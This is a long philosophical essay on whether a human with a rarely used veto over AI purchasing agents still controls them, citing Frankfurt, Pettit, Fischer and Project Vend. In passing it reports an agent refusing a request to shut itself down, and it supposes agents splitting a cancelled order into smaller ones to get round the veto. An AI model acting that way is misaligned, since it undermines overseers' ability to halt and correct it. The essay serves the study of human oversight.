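# Unused veto power and human control of AI-run organizations

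## What it means to hold a veto and never use it

A veto is the power to stop a decision that someone else has made or is about to make. Constitutions give one to presidents, and shareholder agreements often give one to early investors. A company that hands routine work to AI agents (software that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision) can give a human a veto over the agents' decisions. That person may go years without using it, which makes it hard to say whether they still run anything.

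At a hypothetical distributor of industrial parts, AI agents watch the stock, choose suppliers and place 4,000 purchase orders a month. A human director can cancel any order within 24 hours; otherwise it goes through. After 18 months, the agents have placed 72,000 orders and the director has cancelled none. The director holds a *dormant veto*, a recognized power to block decisions, which its holder has not used over a long period.

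Four thousand orders a month is about 130 a day, so a director who gave each one a minute would need more than two hours every day, weekends included. By design, the example doesn't specify whether this director does that, skims a weekly summary, or has not opened the order list since the first month, though the difference matters a good deal.

The nearest documented case is a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI agents run businesses, signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set prices and hours, and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, published in August 2026. The founders only watched at the start, according to RetailOwner's *When an AI agent opens a new store*. But they kept the power to step in, and co-founder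 Lukas Petersson said the lab would use it against an illegal or unethical decision.

They have since stepped in over something milder. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so the lab told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The original problem was an omission. A veto can block a bad decision, but an omission leaves no decision to block. Similarly, the director's power to cancel orders at the distributor doesn't help if the agents fail to reorder a part.

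### Approval, silence and the power to halt

"A human can stop it" describes at least three arrangements, and they differ in what it takes for the power to go unused.

Under *approval for each act*, nothing happens until a person says yes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes small office shops run by an AI agent called Claudius. The company gave Claudius no payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying. The approver uses this kind of power with every yes, so only refusal can lapse. Someone who has approved 72,000 purchases in a row has a dormant veto in that limited sense, but every one of them still depended on that person's approval. For comparison, a second AI agent, acting as the shops' "CEO", turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. It was hardly strict, but its veto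 was not dormant, since it refused roughly one request in nine.

Under *silence as consent*, an act goes ahead unless someone objects in time. The distributor uses this arrangement, and the veto can be fully dormant because the director need not do anything. Silence is also more ambiguous than a signature usually is, because a director who read an order and found it sensible leaves the same record as one who was on holiday.

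The holder of a *general power to halt* can shut the agents down or take away the card at any moment, but nobody submits particular decisions to them. Andon Labs holds a power like this over Luna. Like a fire alarm, such a power normally goes unused, so one can infer little from a long period of disuse alone. It also can't be used against a single decision, so a director who had to stop all purchasing to stop one bad order would put up with quite a few bad orders first.

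A halt must also work without the agent's cooperation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, recounts how a journalist asked another of Andon Labs' agents, Vendo, to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. It refused. Vendo's users were trying to trick it, and one had just sent it a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which it rightly rejected, so the refusal doesn't show how it would have treated Andon Labs. It does illustrate that asking an agent to stop is different from being able to stop it. Anthropic needed that ability when Claudius, after a muddled vote, announced that a staff member had become the shops' chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take control back.

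If the human slept for a month, purchasing would stop under the arrangement that requires approval for each act, while 4,000 orders would go out as usual under the other two.

Real organizations mix them. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves Luna's significant purchases, which is hard to reconcile with Petersson's statement that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Amazon now offers the same mixture to ordinary companies. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that a business can give agents a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. Amazon's Matt Yanchyshyn told Shao that customers can have a human handoff on everything if they like, but that speed matters most at present. An executive at the compliance company Vanta expected agents to take over more of the small, high-volume purchases entirely,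 and people to stay involved in deals of seven figures and up.

A distributor's orders for bearings and gaskets fall on the small, high-volume side of that line. Impatience is one reason for this, and another is structural. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing each of an agent's actions defeats the autonomy it was deployed for, so the human's role shifts towards setting rules beforehand and inspecting results afterwards. If they are right, approval will survive mainly for rare and expensive acts, and most agent actions will be subject to silence as consent or a power to halt, under which a veto can go completely unused.

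### What happened, and what would have happened

Arguments about such a power rely heavily on two terms. The *actual sequence* is the chain of causes that led to a decision. Suppose the agents order 600 bearings. Stock fell below a threshold, a forecast predicted demand, and an agent compared three suppliers and sent the order to the cheapest. The director is not part of that chain unless it extends back to the director's approval of the whole system, which is equally a cause of all 72,000 orders.

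A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the agents had ordered 60,000 bearings, the director would have cancelled the order. Such a claim can be true even if nothing like it ever happened, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. People who say that the director controls the orders usually rely on a counterfactual, because the actual events offer so little evidence of control.

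Zero cancellations in 72,000 orders could mean that the director was careful and the agents never made a serious mistake. It could also mean that the director would have cancelled a bad order but missed the forty that went through, or that the director stopped looking long ago. A log of cancellations can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show whether the director would have noticed a bad order and cancelled it.

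### The tracking and tracing conditions

The most developed account of how a person can control a machine without operating it came out of the dispute over autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners had largely agreed that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but not on what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, which apply to weapons and to automated decisions generally. They present both conditions as necessary, but meeting both may not be enough.

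The *tracking condition* requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The idea of responsiveness draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For machines, the test is whether the system would have behaved differently had the reasons been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Purchasing agents could have the same flaw. If they buy from whoever is cheapest, and for 18 months the cheapest suppliers happen to be lawful and reliable, every order will look well judged.

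The *tracing condition* requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that case meets the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. A software vendor and a trusting director could create the same situation at the distributor without either acting in bad faith.

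An unused veto seems to satisfy both conditions easily. On this account the "system" includes the human operators as well as the software, so the director and the agents together appear to meet the tracking condition. If an order were bad, the director would cancel it, and the outcome would change. Because that claim is conditional, an empty cancellation log cannot refute it. Refuting it would require finding a bad order that went through. The tracing condition looks even easier to satisfy, since a briefing and a name on the organization chart do much to put someone "in a position to understand".

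The controller also doesn't have to act under this account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a controller need not be close to the outcome in space or time, or be its immediate cause. They discuss airline pilots, who by default defer to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but can override it. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) list as one of the approach's attractions that it keeps people in control while minimizing their active role. A veto that nobody ever has to use would be the extreme case of such control.

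The discount is smaller than it looks. The tracking condition requires responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and a private intention to cancel bad orders is neither. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that being "in the loop" amounts to control, since a person can be able to intervene but lack the information or options to do it sensibly. Their pilot must check before take-off, personally or through others, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Mecacci and colleagues, though interested in reducing the driver's role, warn that people can be given nominal control over more than a human mind can manage. Whether 130 orders a day exceeds that limit depends on what the director sees of them.

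The tracking condition requires only that a system follow human reasons, so a system can meet it by following the reasons of designers or legislators even where it ignores the operator's. The distributor's agents might therefore be under meaningful human control by engineers at the firm that built them. That would be somewhat reassuring, but it would not put the director in control.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reasons, which matters when orders can only be cancelled one at a time. *Proximal* reasons are close to a single act, such as low stock or a cheap supplier. *Distal* reasons include the plans and standing commitments that a whole series of acts should serve. A system can follow the proximal reasons faultlessly and still miss the distal ones. Each of the 72,000 orders might be sensible on its own, even if together they leave the company dependent on one factory.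 The director would then not have seen a single order in those 18 months that plainly deserved cancelling.

### Control, answerability and durability

Calling the director "in charge" combines three questions that can have different answers, so it does not settle the matter.

Whether the director *controls* the orders depends on how the director's reasons relate to what the agents buy. Philosophers disagree about whether being ready to intervene can ever be enough for control. The most favorable example for the view that it can is Harry Frankfurt's driver, who coasts downhill, content with the car's course and ready to steer.

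The director is *answerable* for these orders if the director must explain, make amends or pay when one does harm. Baum and colleagues defend a strict form of answerability, which applies regardless of fault because the person who deployed the agent had an earlier chance to take precautions. On that view, the director answers for a ruinous order even if no one could have caught it within 24 hours. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tie answerability more closely to control. They warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court, but even they accept that some legal liability needs only a simple causal connection. Andon Labs formally employs every worker in Luna's shop, so it has an employer's duties to them whether it or Luna makes the decisions. Answerability is therefore poor evidence of control, since a company can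 quickly create it by contract.

The veto is *durable* if it will still work when someone needs it. This depends partly on the systems around it. If suppliers cut their dispatch time to six hours, a cancellation in the twentieth hour is too late to stop the shipment and only starts a return. If a software migration drops the director's permissions, nobody will find out until the director tries to use them. Durability also depends on the person holding the veto, and there is some cause for worry here because reviewers in experiments tend to miss more faults when faults are rare.

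Something similar happened at Anthropic, although the people involved were testing an agent and held no veto over it. For months, employees tried to talk the agent, Claudius, into bad deals. Then the attempts tailed off, and Anthropic remarked that an AI-run business in the office had come to seem surprisingly normal. To get fresh testers, the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that it lost over $1,000 there, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Claudius had improved by then, with better tools and prompts, but some of the calm in Anthropic's office had come from the staff losing interest.

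## Control by being ready to intervene

The example of the driver who coasts downhill comes from *The Problem of Action*, a 1978 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt wanted to know what separates things people do, such as raising an arm, from things that merely happen in their bodies, such as a twitch. The leading answer at the time, Donald Davidson's, was that a movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires cause it. Frankfurt thought it depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is happening, rather than on what came before it.

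A movement is purposive, in Frankfurt's sense, if something is ready to correct it when outside forces would push it off course. It is a person's action if the person is the one ready to correct it. The adjustment of the pupils to light is purposive but is not an action, because a mechanism in the body controls it rather than the person.

This kind of control does not require any actual correction. In Frankfurt's example, gravity alone moves the car, and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt says the driver still guides the car because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so "more or less effectively". The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci quotes this reason in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, but argues that it is inconsistent with a more famous case of Frankfurt's from 1969.

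Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, explains why a theory of action needs a passive kind of control, in which someone is ready and able to intervene but does not. If controlling something were always a further action, explaining action by control would just be explaining action by more action. A dormant veto looks like a textbook case of this passive control, called *standby control*.

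### The driver's conditions at the distributor

To be prepared, the director must already be willing to cancel bad orders and have some idea of what a bad order looks like. The driver easily meets both conditions, because the ditch is visible and nobody wants to end up in it. Bad orders are harder to spot, since six hundred bearings may be a sensible purchase in March and far too many in April. A director with no view about demand is not prepared to cancel the April order, even if willing to cancel bad orders in general.

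People can also be prepared for more or fewer situations. In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) distinguishes agents that can work out a plan for whatever comes up from agents that have a ready plan for each of a few situations, such as a team of lifeguards who know what to do about a rip current, a cramp or a drift towards rocks. A director whose only rule is to cancel any order above $50,000 is like the lifeguards, and guides the orders only to avoid that one danger.

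Being in a position to intervene requires working equipment and the knowledge that it exists. A cancel button that came unplugged in the third month would fail the first requirement, even if all 72,000 orders would have gone out just the same. Pettit holds that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere has, strictly speaking, no power to interfere. If a new director took over and nobody mentioned the 24-hour window, the director would not have the veto, even though it still existed in the software.

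The director's ability to intervene also depends on where their information comes from. Frankfurt required that whatever explains a disturbance should not also explain the correction, so that the corrector is independent of what it corrects. Suppose the agents write the director's weekly summary. A forecasting error that leads them to order 60,000 bearings could also lead them to describe the order as routine, and the director would read the summary and let the order stand. Even with a working button and the willingness to use it, the director would be relying on the process that had gone wrong to provide the warning.

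"More or less effectively" is a lenient standard that a driver with worn brakes can meet. The bigger problem is that the director can only stop an action, whereas Frankfurt's corrections keep a movement on course towards its end, as steering keeps a car on the road. If the director cancels the order for 60,000 bearings, the company has no bearings until the agents order again, and the veto doesn't determine how many they order next time.

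Some of Frankfurt's successors require more than the ability to stop a movement. *Agentially Controlled Action*, which criticizes Yair Levy's version of the theory, reports that his version also requires an agent to be able to continue the movement. The director can stop any single order. But if the AI agents went down, nobody could place 130 orders a day by hand, so the director couldn't continue purchasing the way someone walking can continue to walk. The comparison with the driver therefore supports the claim that the director controls whether a particular order goes through much better than it supports the claim that the director controls purchasing as a whole.

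### What a standby cause explains

If the director meets Frankfurt's conditions but never intervenes, it is still unclear how the director is connected to the orders that went through. Pettit faced a similar problem in economics. Economists explain much of social life by self-interest, yet people seldom seem to think about their own interests when they help a friend, vote or return a phone call.

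Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, suggests that self-interest has a "virtual" presence when people act from habit or custom, as they mostly do. They begin to weigh what they stand to gain or lose when following custom is about to seriously harm their interests. Self-interest is then a standby cause, which has no effect while habit produces results the person can accept, but guides what they do when it doesn't.

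Pettit concedes much of the objection that a cause that does nothing explains nothing. Suppose a ball rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts, which would nudge it back if anything pushed it aside. Nothing does, and the ball never touches them. The posts explain why the ball would have kept to its line if the wind had blown, but not why it started rolling straight or why it is rolling straight now. Pettit calls this property *resilience* and argues that explanations of it are ordinary in science. The biologist R. A. Fisher gave one for the equal numbers of males and females in many species. If one sex becomes scarce, parents who produce more of it gain an advantage, and the ratio returns to equality. This explains why the ratio is stable, but not how it came about.

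Pettit's social examples have the same structure. American slaveholders justified their conduct on more or less religious grounds, and Pettit is willing to suppose that they acted on those grounds. Their economic interests could still explain why slaveholding was so resilient before the Civil War, since those interests would have pulled would-be reformers back.

The events that led the distributor to buy 600 bearings explain the purchase without any mention of the director. If Frankfurt's conditions hold, the director explains why the company would not have bought 60,000, and more generally why its purchasing would stay sensible even if something went wrong.

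That is less than people usually mean by running a department. In Pettit's model, self-interest takes effect only when results fall below a level the person will accept, which varies from person to person, so it doesn't pick the best course. Likewise, if a dozen suppliers were all acceptable to the director, the director would have no influence over which of them got the order. By standing by, the director controls only the range within which the orders stay. If the director reacts only to the threat of ruin, that range is very wide, and the agents could raise the company's costs by a third without prompting the director to intervene.

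A narrower range requires earlier alarms. Pettit lists signals that could prompt a person to consider their self-interest: the situation is unusual, it is of a kind that has hurt them before, their peers are doing better, or their behavior has drifted while their circumstances have not changed. In purchasing, the equivalents could be a first order in a new country, a return to a supplier that once shipped defective gaskets, a competitor's report of lower costs, or an average order that grows by 2% a month while sales stay flat. A company could alert its director to any of these.

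But someone has to respond to the alarm, and the argument that the director will do so is weaker than Pettit's. Pettit relies on the idea that few people ignore a threat to their own interests, which he takes to be common wisdom going back at least 2,000 years. There is no comparable tradition that managers reliably protect other people's money. A director who owns the business has something like the motive Pettit's argument needs. A salaried director who would lose nothing from an overpriced order might act out of professional pride or fear of an audit, but we would need evidence to know how reliably these motives work.

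Pettit adds that a factor that makes a pattern resilient has often already rescued that pattern from some past danger. The cancellation log contains no such history for the director. Tieffenbach (2016) finds that virtual self-interest helps to interpret economic explanations, but doubts that it reconciles the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one. That doubt is about human motives, though, and the idea of a resilience explanation can hold even if the doubt is correct.

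### The master who never interferes

Pettit's political philosophy gives standby control a much larger role. It belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that to be free is to be under no one else's will. The Romans counted a slave as unfree even if a kind master let him do as he liked. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit describes a person whose doors are all open, but with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. The person can walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper lets them, and Pettit says the doorkeeper has "virtual or standby" control over the choice.

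A modern counterpart is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit maintains that the employee still depends on the employer's will. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that republicans are worrying about other possible worlds instead of what happens in this one. Pettit replies by distinguishing what is possible *for* this employer, who can fire the employee today, from the possibility *that* someone will buy the company next year and acquire the same power. Only the current employer has power over the employee now, and that power is an actual fact about their relationship, even if the employer is unlikely to use it.

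An unused veto is an actual power, not just a hypothetical one. A director who holds a veto has power over the orders even when they don't use it, whereas a director to whom the board might one day grant a veto has no such power yet.

Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer do not accept Pettit's conclusion about freedom. As Moen describes their view, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them from doing it, so another person's mere power to interfere does not make them unfree. They can still agree that the power exists while denying that it takes away any of the person's freedom.

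The example doesn't show that the power-holder controls what the other person *does*. Suppose two newspaper owners each let a columnist write about anything. One owner would prefer sport and the other cookery. Each could kill any column, but neither would, whatever its subject. Both columnists write about chess. Each owner has power over a columnist, whose livelihood depends on the owner's continued indulgence, but neither owner's wishes affect what the column is about. The columnists would still write about chess if the owners swapped tastes or newspapers.

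Pettit's account of what an agent is yields the same distinction. An agent controls for an effect if it can reliably bring that effect about across a range of circumstances, guided by its picture of what is going on. The indulgent owners don't control for any subject, since they would let every subject through. They would start to control for subjects if they became disposed to step in.

Standby control over an outcome requires a readiness to intervene. A driver who could brake but wouldn't, whatever appeared on the road, is in effect a passenger. Domination doesn't require that readiness, because Pettit's complaint is about dependence on another's will. So the director's formal right to cancel establishes power over the agents, much as the owners have power over their columnists. This doesn't imply that anybody has wronged the software, since Pettit treats domination as an ill that matters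 only for the people it affects. Whether the director also controls the orders depends on what it would take to make the director cancel one.

### The argument and the missing aims of a car

The case for the director can now be set out in three premises.

1. A person controls a process if they are prepared to intervene when it goes wrong and are in a position to do so more or less effectively.
2. The director is prepared to cancel bad orders.
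3. The director is in a position to cancel them more or less effectively.
4. Therefore the director controls the orders, although the director has never cancelled one.

The conclusion follows if "controls the orders" means keeping them within a range rather than choosing among them. None of the premises limits how long a director can go without cancelling an order. If a driver can guide a car for a minute without touching the wheel, then by the same reasoning a director can control orders for 18 months, or for 18 years, without cancelling any. Anyone who thinks long disuse matters has to show that it makes the second or third premise false, for instance because directors lose the knowledge or the will to cancel.

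Those two premises are factual claims about one person and one company, but the first premise is philosophical and stretches Frankfurt's idea a long way. Frankfurt was explaining how people relate to their own bodily movements and used the car as an illustration. Applying his idea to a set of agents that pursue a target is a further step, because a car has no aims of its own.

An agent with a target might look for a way around a veto, whereas gravity does not adapt when a driver brakes on a hill. If the director cancels an order for 5,000 gaskets, the agents may record a shortage and place ten orders for 500. They would be treating the cancellation as one more obstacle to meeting their target, not defying the director. The third premise therefore requires more than a working button, because the veto has to work against agents that adapt to it. A rider on a quiet horse with loose reins may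 be a better comparison than the driver. The horse has its own aims, and the rider can control it only if it responds to the reins.

An owner can have power over a columnist who has aims of their own, so the director could likewise have power over the agents even though they have aims. But the owners in that example were not ready to use their power, and the driver, who was ready to intervene, had nobody else's aims to contend with. The director's supporters need an example that combines readiness to intervene with power over someone who has their own aims, and neither of these does.

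A process with aims might also be in control, alongside whoever is ready to intervene. Di Nucci discusses a gunman, Ian, who shoots at Jen while an invisible superhero stands by, ready to correct the bullet's path if it strays. The shot is accurate, so the superhero does nothing. Di Nucci suggests that both may have guidance over the shot, so that both kill Jen, and supports this by noting that the superhero could easily have saved her. By the same reasoning, the director and the agents could both control an order for bearings.

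This account counts the director as in control without denying that the agents are too, but it may also count many other people. The finance chief may be just as ready to freeze the company account if purchasing goes wrong, and the head of the warehouse just as ready to refuse the delivery. If readiness and ability to intervene are enough, they all control the orders. It would then be true that the director controls the orders, but this wouldn't distinguish the director from the others, and people who ask who is in charge usually want that distinction.

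### Watching the road

The driver also watches the road. Some philosophers think that this, rather than the ability to brake, gives the driver control. *Agentially Controlled Action* defends their position against what it calls mere capacity views, which hold that being able to intervene is enough for control. It argues that this ability alone explains neither control nor action, and its main evidence is the example of breathing.

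Quiet breathing runs without the person's help. Sensors track carbon dioxide in the blood, centers in the brainstem set the depth and rhythm of each breath, and muscles in the chest and abdomen carry it out. The person can take over at any moment, and does so when short of breath, which involves the motor cortex. Someone breathing quietly at a desk therefore meets the same conditions as the driver, because they would step in if their air supply were at risk and would usually succeed. Yet philosophers on both sides treat quiet breathing as a standard example of something that merely happens in the body. If the capacity to take over made breathing an action, then breathing during sleep would also be an action for anyone who can wake up and gasp for air.

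This example is awkward for the director because the distributor's purchasing is much like breathing. It has its own sensors and thresholds, it runs whether or not anyone is paying attention, and a higher authority can interrupt it.

The capacity theorists Di Nucci and Levy anticipated this difficulty. They answered that control over such processes is too limited to count, since nobody can hold off blinking or breathing indefinitely. *Agentially Controlled Action* responds that control over many real actions, such as keeping an arm raised, is limited too. Control over some automatic processes, meanwhile, has hardly any limits. People with phagophobia, a fear of swallowing, avoid swallowing for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably override their automatic posture indefinitely. Even if the limited-control answer succeeded, it would not help the director much, because the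 director's control is also limited. The director can block any order but can't block all of them for long without emptying the warehouse.

Another possible repair is to require that people be aware of their ability to step in, but both readings of "aware" cause problems. If people must be thinking about the ability, then experienced drivers do not control their gear changes, because they give no thought to how they would correct a slip. If people only need to be able to bring it to mind when necessary, then quiet breathing again counts as controlled.

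Capacity theorists still have a good reason not to go back to Davidson's theory. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally, and Di Nucci argues that this is because he lacked control. The example shows that a person can cause something, and even have wanted it, without controlling it when it happens. So although the director helped to cause all 72,000 orders by approving the system, it doesn't follow that the director controls them.

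The charge that readiness explains nothing is too strong, although readiness does not explain the particular order for 600 bearings. Di Nucci allows that causal mechanisms make up a person's guidance, and suggests that an unused ability might be a disposition, like fragility. Pettit's posts indicate what such a disposition can explain.

*Agentially Controlled Action* finds causes in the driver that operate while the movement is under way, so it does not return to Davidson either. She tracks her speed, predicts where the car is going and keeps deciding to leave the wheel alone. According to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, whose work the paper draws on, decisions of this kind take a few hundred milliseconds each. A driver who shut her eyes or let her mind wander would no longer be in control. Alfred Mele had proposed a different cause, a standing intention that sustains the drive all the way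 down, but the capacity theorist Jing Zhu replied that such an intention might make the drive less likely to succeed.

The two sides can agree that the driver with her eyes shut is not in control. A capacity theorist can say that she isn't in a position to intervene when necessary, because she won't know when it is necessary. A director who reads all 130 orders a day and lets each of them pass is in control on either theory. On the capacity theory, this is because the director is ready to intervene, and on the other theory it is because the director makes 130 small decisions a day. A director who hasn't opened the list since the first month and has no other source of warning is not in control on either theory.

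The theories disagree about a director who never looks at the orders but has a good alarm. Suppose software independent of the agents checks the price, quantity and supplier of every order, and calls the director if something is wrong. The software has never called. If it works, and the director would answer and act, then Frankfurt's conditions hold. On the causal view, the director does not control the orders, because the director is doing nothing about them.

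The causal view seems right that this director isn't doing the buying. But Frankfurt and these critics were mainly arguing about what makes a movement somebody's *action*, and a person can have a kind of control over things that are not their actions. Critics of guidance theories sometimes use the example of a physiotherapist who moves a patient's arm up and down, loosely enough that the patient could stop it. Moving the arm is still the physiotherapist's action, but it is up to the patient whether the arm keeps moving.

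The director with the alarm is in roughly the patient's position. The agents do the buying, and the director decides whether a purchase that sets off the alarm goes through. How much control this gives the director depends on what the alarm checks. An alarm that checks the price, quantity and supplier of each order separately would not go off as the agents made the company dependent on a single factory.

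## The human as Frankfurt's idle intervener

Nine years before his example of the coasting driver, Frankfurt described another person who stands ready to intervene but does nothing, and that example seems to count against the director. It appears in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969), which discusses a principle that philosophers accepted even when they agreed on little else about free will. Frankfurt called it the principle of alternate possibilities: a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise.

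If earlier events settle everything that happens later, as determinists believe, then arguably nobody can ever do otherwise, and this principle implies that nobody is ever to blame. Frankfurt thought the principle was false. He thought it seemed true because in the usual examples, such as hypnosis, whatever makes an act unavoidable also produces it. But something could make an act unavoidable without helping to produce it, and he saw no reason why that should excuse anyone.

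### Black and Jones

Frankfurt begins with Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One version of Jones is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. Another panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. A third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt holds this third man fully responsible. An opponent can reply that this man did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

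The final version closes that loophole. A man named Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, but would rather not reveal this unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will force the decision by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain, whichever the opponent agrees would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent, since, in Frankfurt's words, "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

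Philosophers call such stories *Frankfurt-style cases* and the person in Black's position a *counterfactual intervener*. At the distributor, the agents seem to be in Jones's position and the director in Black's. The agents order 600 bearings, and the director, who would have stepped in if they had ordered 60,000, does nothing. Without the director, all 72,000 orders would have gone out anyway. If Black's presence changes nothing about Jones's act, the director's presence should change nothing about the orders, and they belong to the agents.

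### Where the comparison breaks down

Black can make Jones do what Black wants, whatever Jones would prefer. The director can only block some of the many orders the agents could place, and can't make them place a particular one. The agents could have bought 580 bearings or used the second-cheapest supplier, and the director would have allowed either order. So unlike Jones, they could have done otherwise. If the veto works, the only thing they could not have done is get a ruinous order past the director.

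*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) offers a closer match. A thug thinks about robbing an elderly driver stopped with a flat tire, but decides against it. Unknown to the thug, the Mafia has hidden drugs in the trunk, and five armed men in nearby cars have orders to shoot anyone who threatens the driver. Fischer says that the thug may be responsible for deciding not to rob the man, and for not trying, but isn't responsible for not robbing him, since the robbery was impossible. The gunmen hold something like a veto. By the same reasoning, the agents can take credit for the sensible orders they chose, but not for the fact that no ruinous order ever went through, provided that the director would have stopped one. That doesn't transfer the credit to the director, just as the gunmen get no credit for the thug's restraint.

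Peter van Inwagen used a similar division to defend the principle, arguing that Jones is responsible for the particular act he performs but not for the general fact that he does what Black wants in one way or another. Jones could have avoided the particular act, since any act that Black forced on him would have been a different one. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, objects that this depends on a doubtful rule about when two events are the same. If the Emperor of Japan had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would be odd to conclude that a different attack took place. Even without that rule, the division is useful at the distributor, where the agents determine which order goes out and the director can guarantee at most a general fact about all the orders.

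Black also knows much more than the director does. Frankfurt calls him an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide and explains in a footnote how he could be one. Jones has often faced the same choice, and his face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. Black has seen both kinds of decision and learned to tell them apart. The director has seen 72,000 acceptable-looking orders but has never knowingly seen a bad one. The director therefore knows what a normal order looks like, but may not know which features would change if something went wrong. Someone who had spent a year at a firm with a purchasing scandal might be better at judging when to intervene.

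Frankfurt asks whether Jones should be excused, and answers that Black's readiness to intervene is no excuse because it doesn't explain why Jones acted. If anything, Frankfurt suggests that Black does have control, since he writes that Black will have his way whatever Jones prefers, and that what Jones does "is not up to him". Jones determines only whether Black has to intervene. So the case allows a person to be fully responsible for an act that someone else has already ensured will happen. Showing that the agents produced the orders therefore doesn't show that the director had no control over them.

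However, Black's ability to guarantee the result does not by itself show that he has control. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place, as could natural forces with no will or design behind them. Suppose the distributor's warehouse has room for 5,000 bearings and the drivers turn back anything that won't fit. The walls then keep out a delivery of 60,000 as reliably as an attentive director would, but nobody thinks the walls control purchasing. If the director has control, it must come from something that walls lack, such as the ability to judge which orders are bad. A fixed rule that blocks every order above $50,000 is more like the walls, although someone chose the figure.

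Replacing Jones with a machine is harder. Jones is an ordinary adult who would be responsible if Black weren't there, and Frankfurt uses the story only to test whether Black's presence takes that responsibility away. If AI agents aren't morally responsible to begin with, there is no responsibility for the human's presence to take away.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have the best-known account of what someone in Jones's position needs to be morally responsible for an act. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden 2018) summarizes two requirements. The act must come from a process of the agent's own that responds suitably to reasons, and the agent must see itself as the author of what that process does. Purchasing agents might meet the first requirement. The second is much less certain, and a log entry that reads "I chose the cheapest supplier" is weak evidence for it, because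 software can produce that sentence whether or not it sees itself that way. If the agents fall short, they still place the orders but aren't morally responsible for them. The director doesn't become responsible by default as the nearest human, and the people who built the agents or chose to deploy them may be more responsible.

### A car with two sets of controls

In 1982, Fischer used "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise. In his version of the case, Black is a neurosurgeon with a computer connected to Jones's brain, and he would make Jones vote for Reagan if Jones were going to do anything else. Jones therefore has no control, in this sense, over how he votes, even though he votes for Reagan in the normal way and nobody interferes. Fischer later decided that "control" covered two different things and named each.

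Fischer's 1997 paper describes a driver who turns right in a car that works properly, and who could have turned left. The driver has *guidance control* insofar as they actually guide the car, and *regulative control* insofar as they have the power to guide it differently. Fischer's guidance control differs from what Frankfurt meant by guidance, because Frankfurt's driver guides the car downhill just by being ready to steer, whereas Fischer's driver has to be steering.

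In a driving-school car with dual controls, a student steers to the right. The instructor is happy with that, but would have used the second set of controls to send the car right if the student had started to go anywhere else. The student therefore has guidance control without regulative control. Fischer focuses on the student, who is in Jones's position, and holds that guidance control is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

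The director is like the instructor, who isn't steering but could send the car somewhere else. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, suggests that English marks this difference with a preposition, since someone can be *in* control of their behavior without having control *over* it. He was writing about people's control of their own conduct, so applying the distinction to someone else's is a stretch, but it fits the distributor fairly well. The agents are in control of the buying, and the director may have some control over it.

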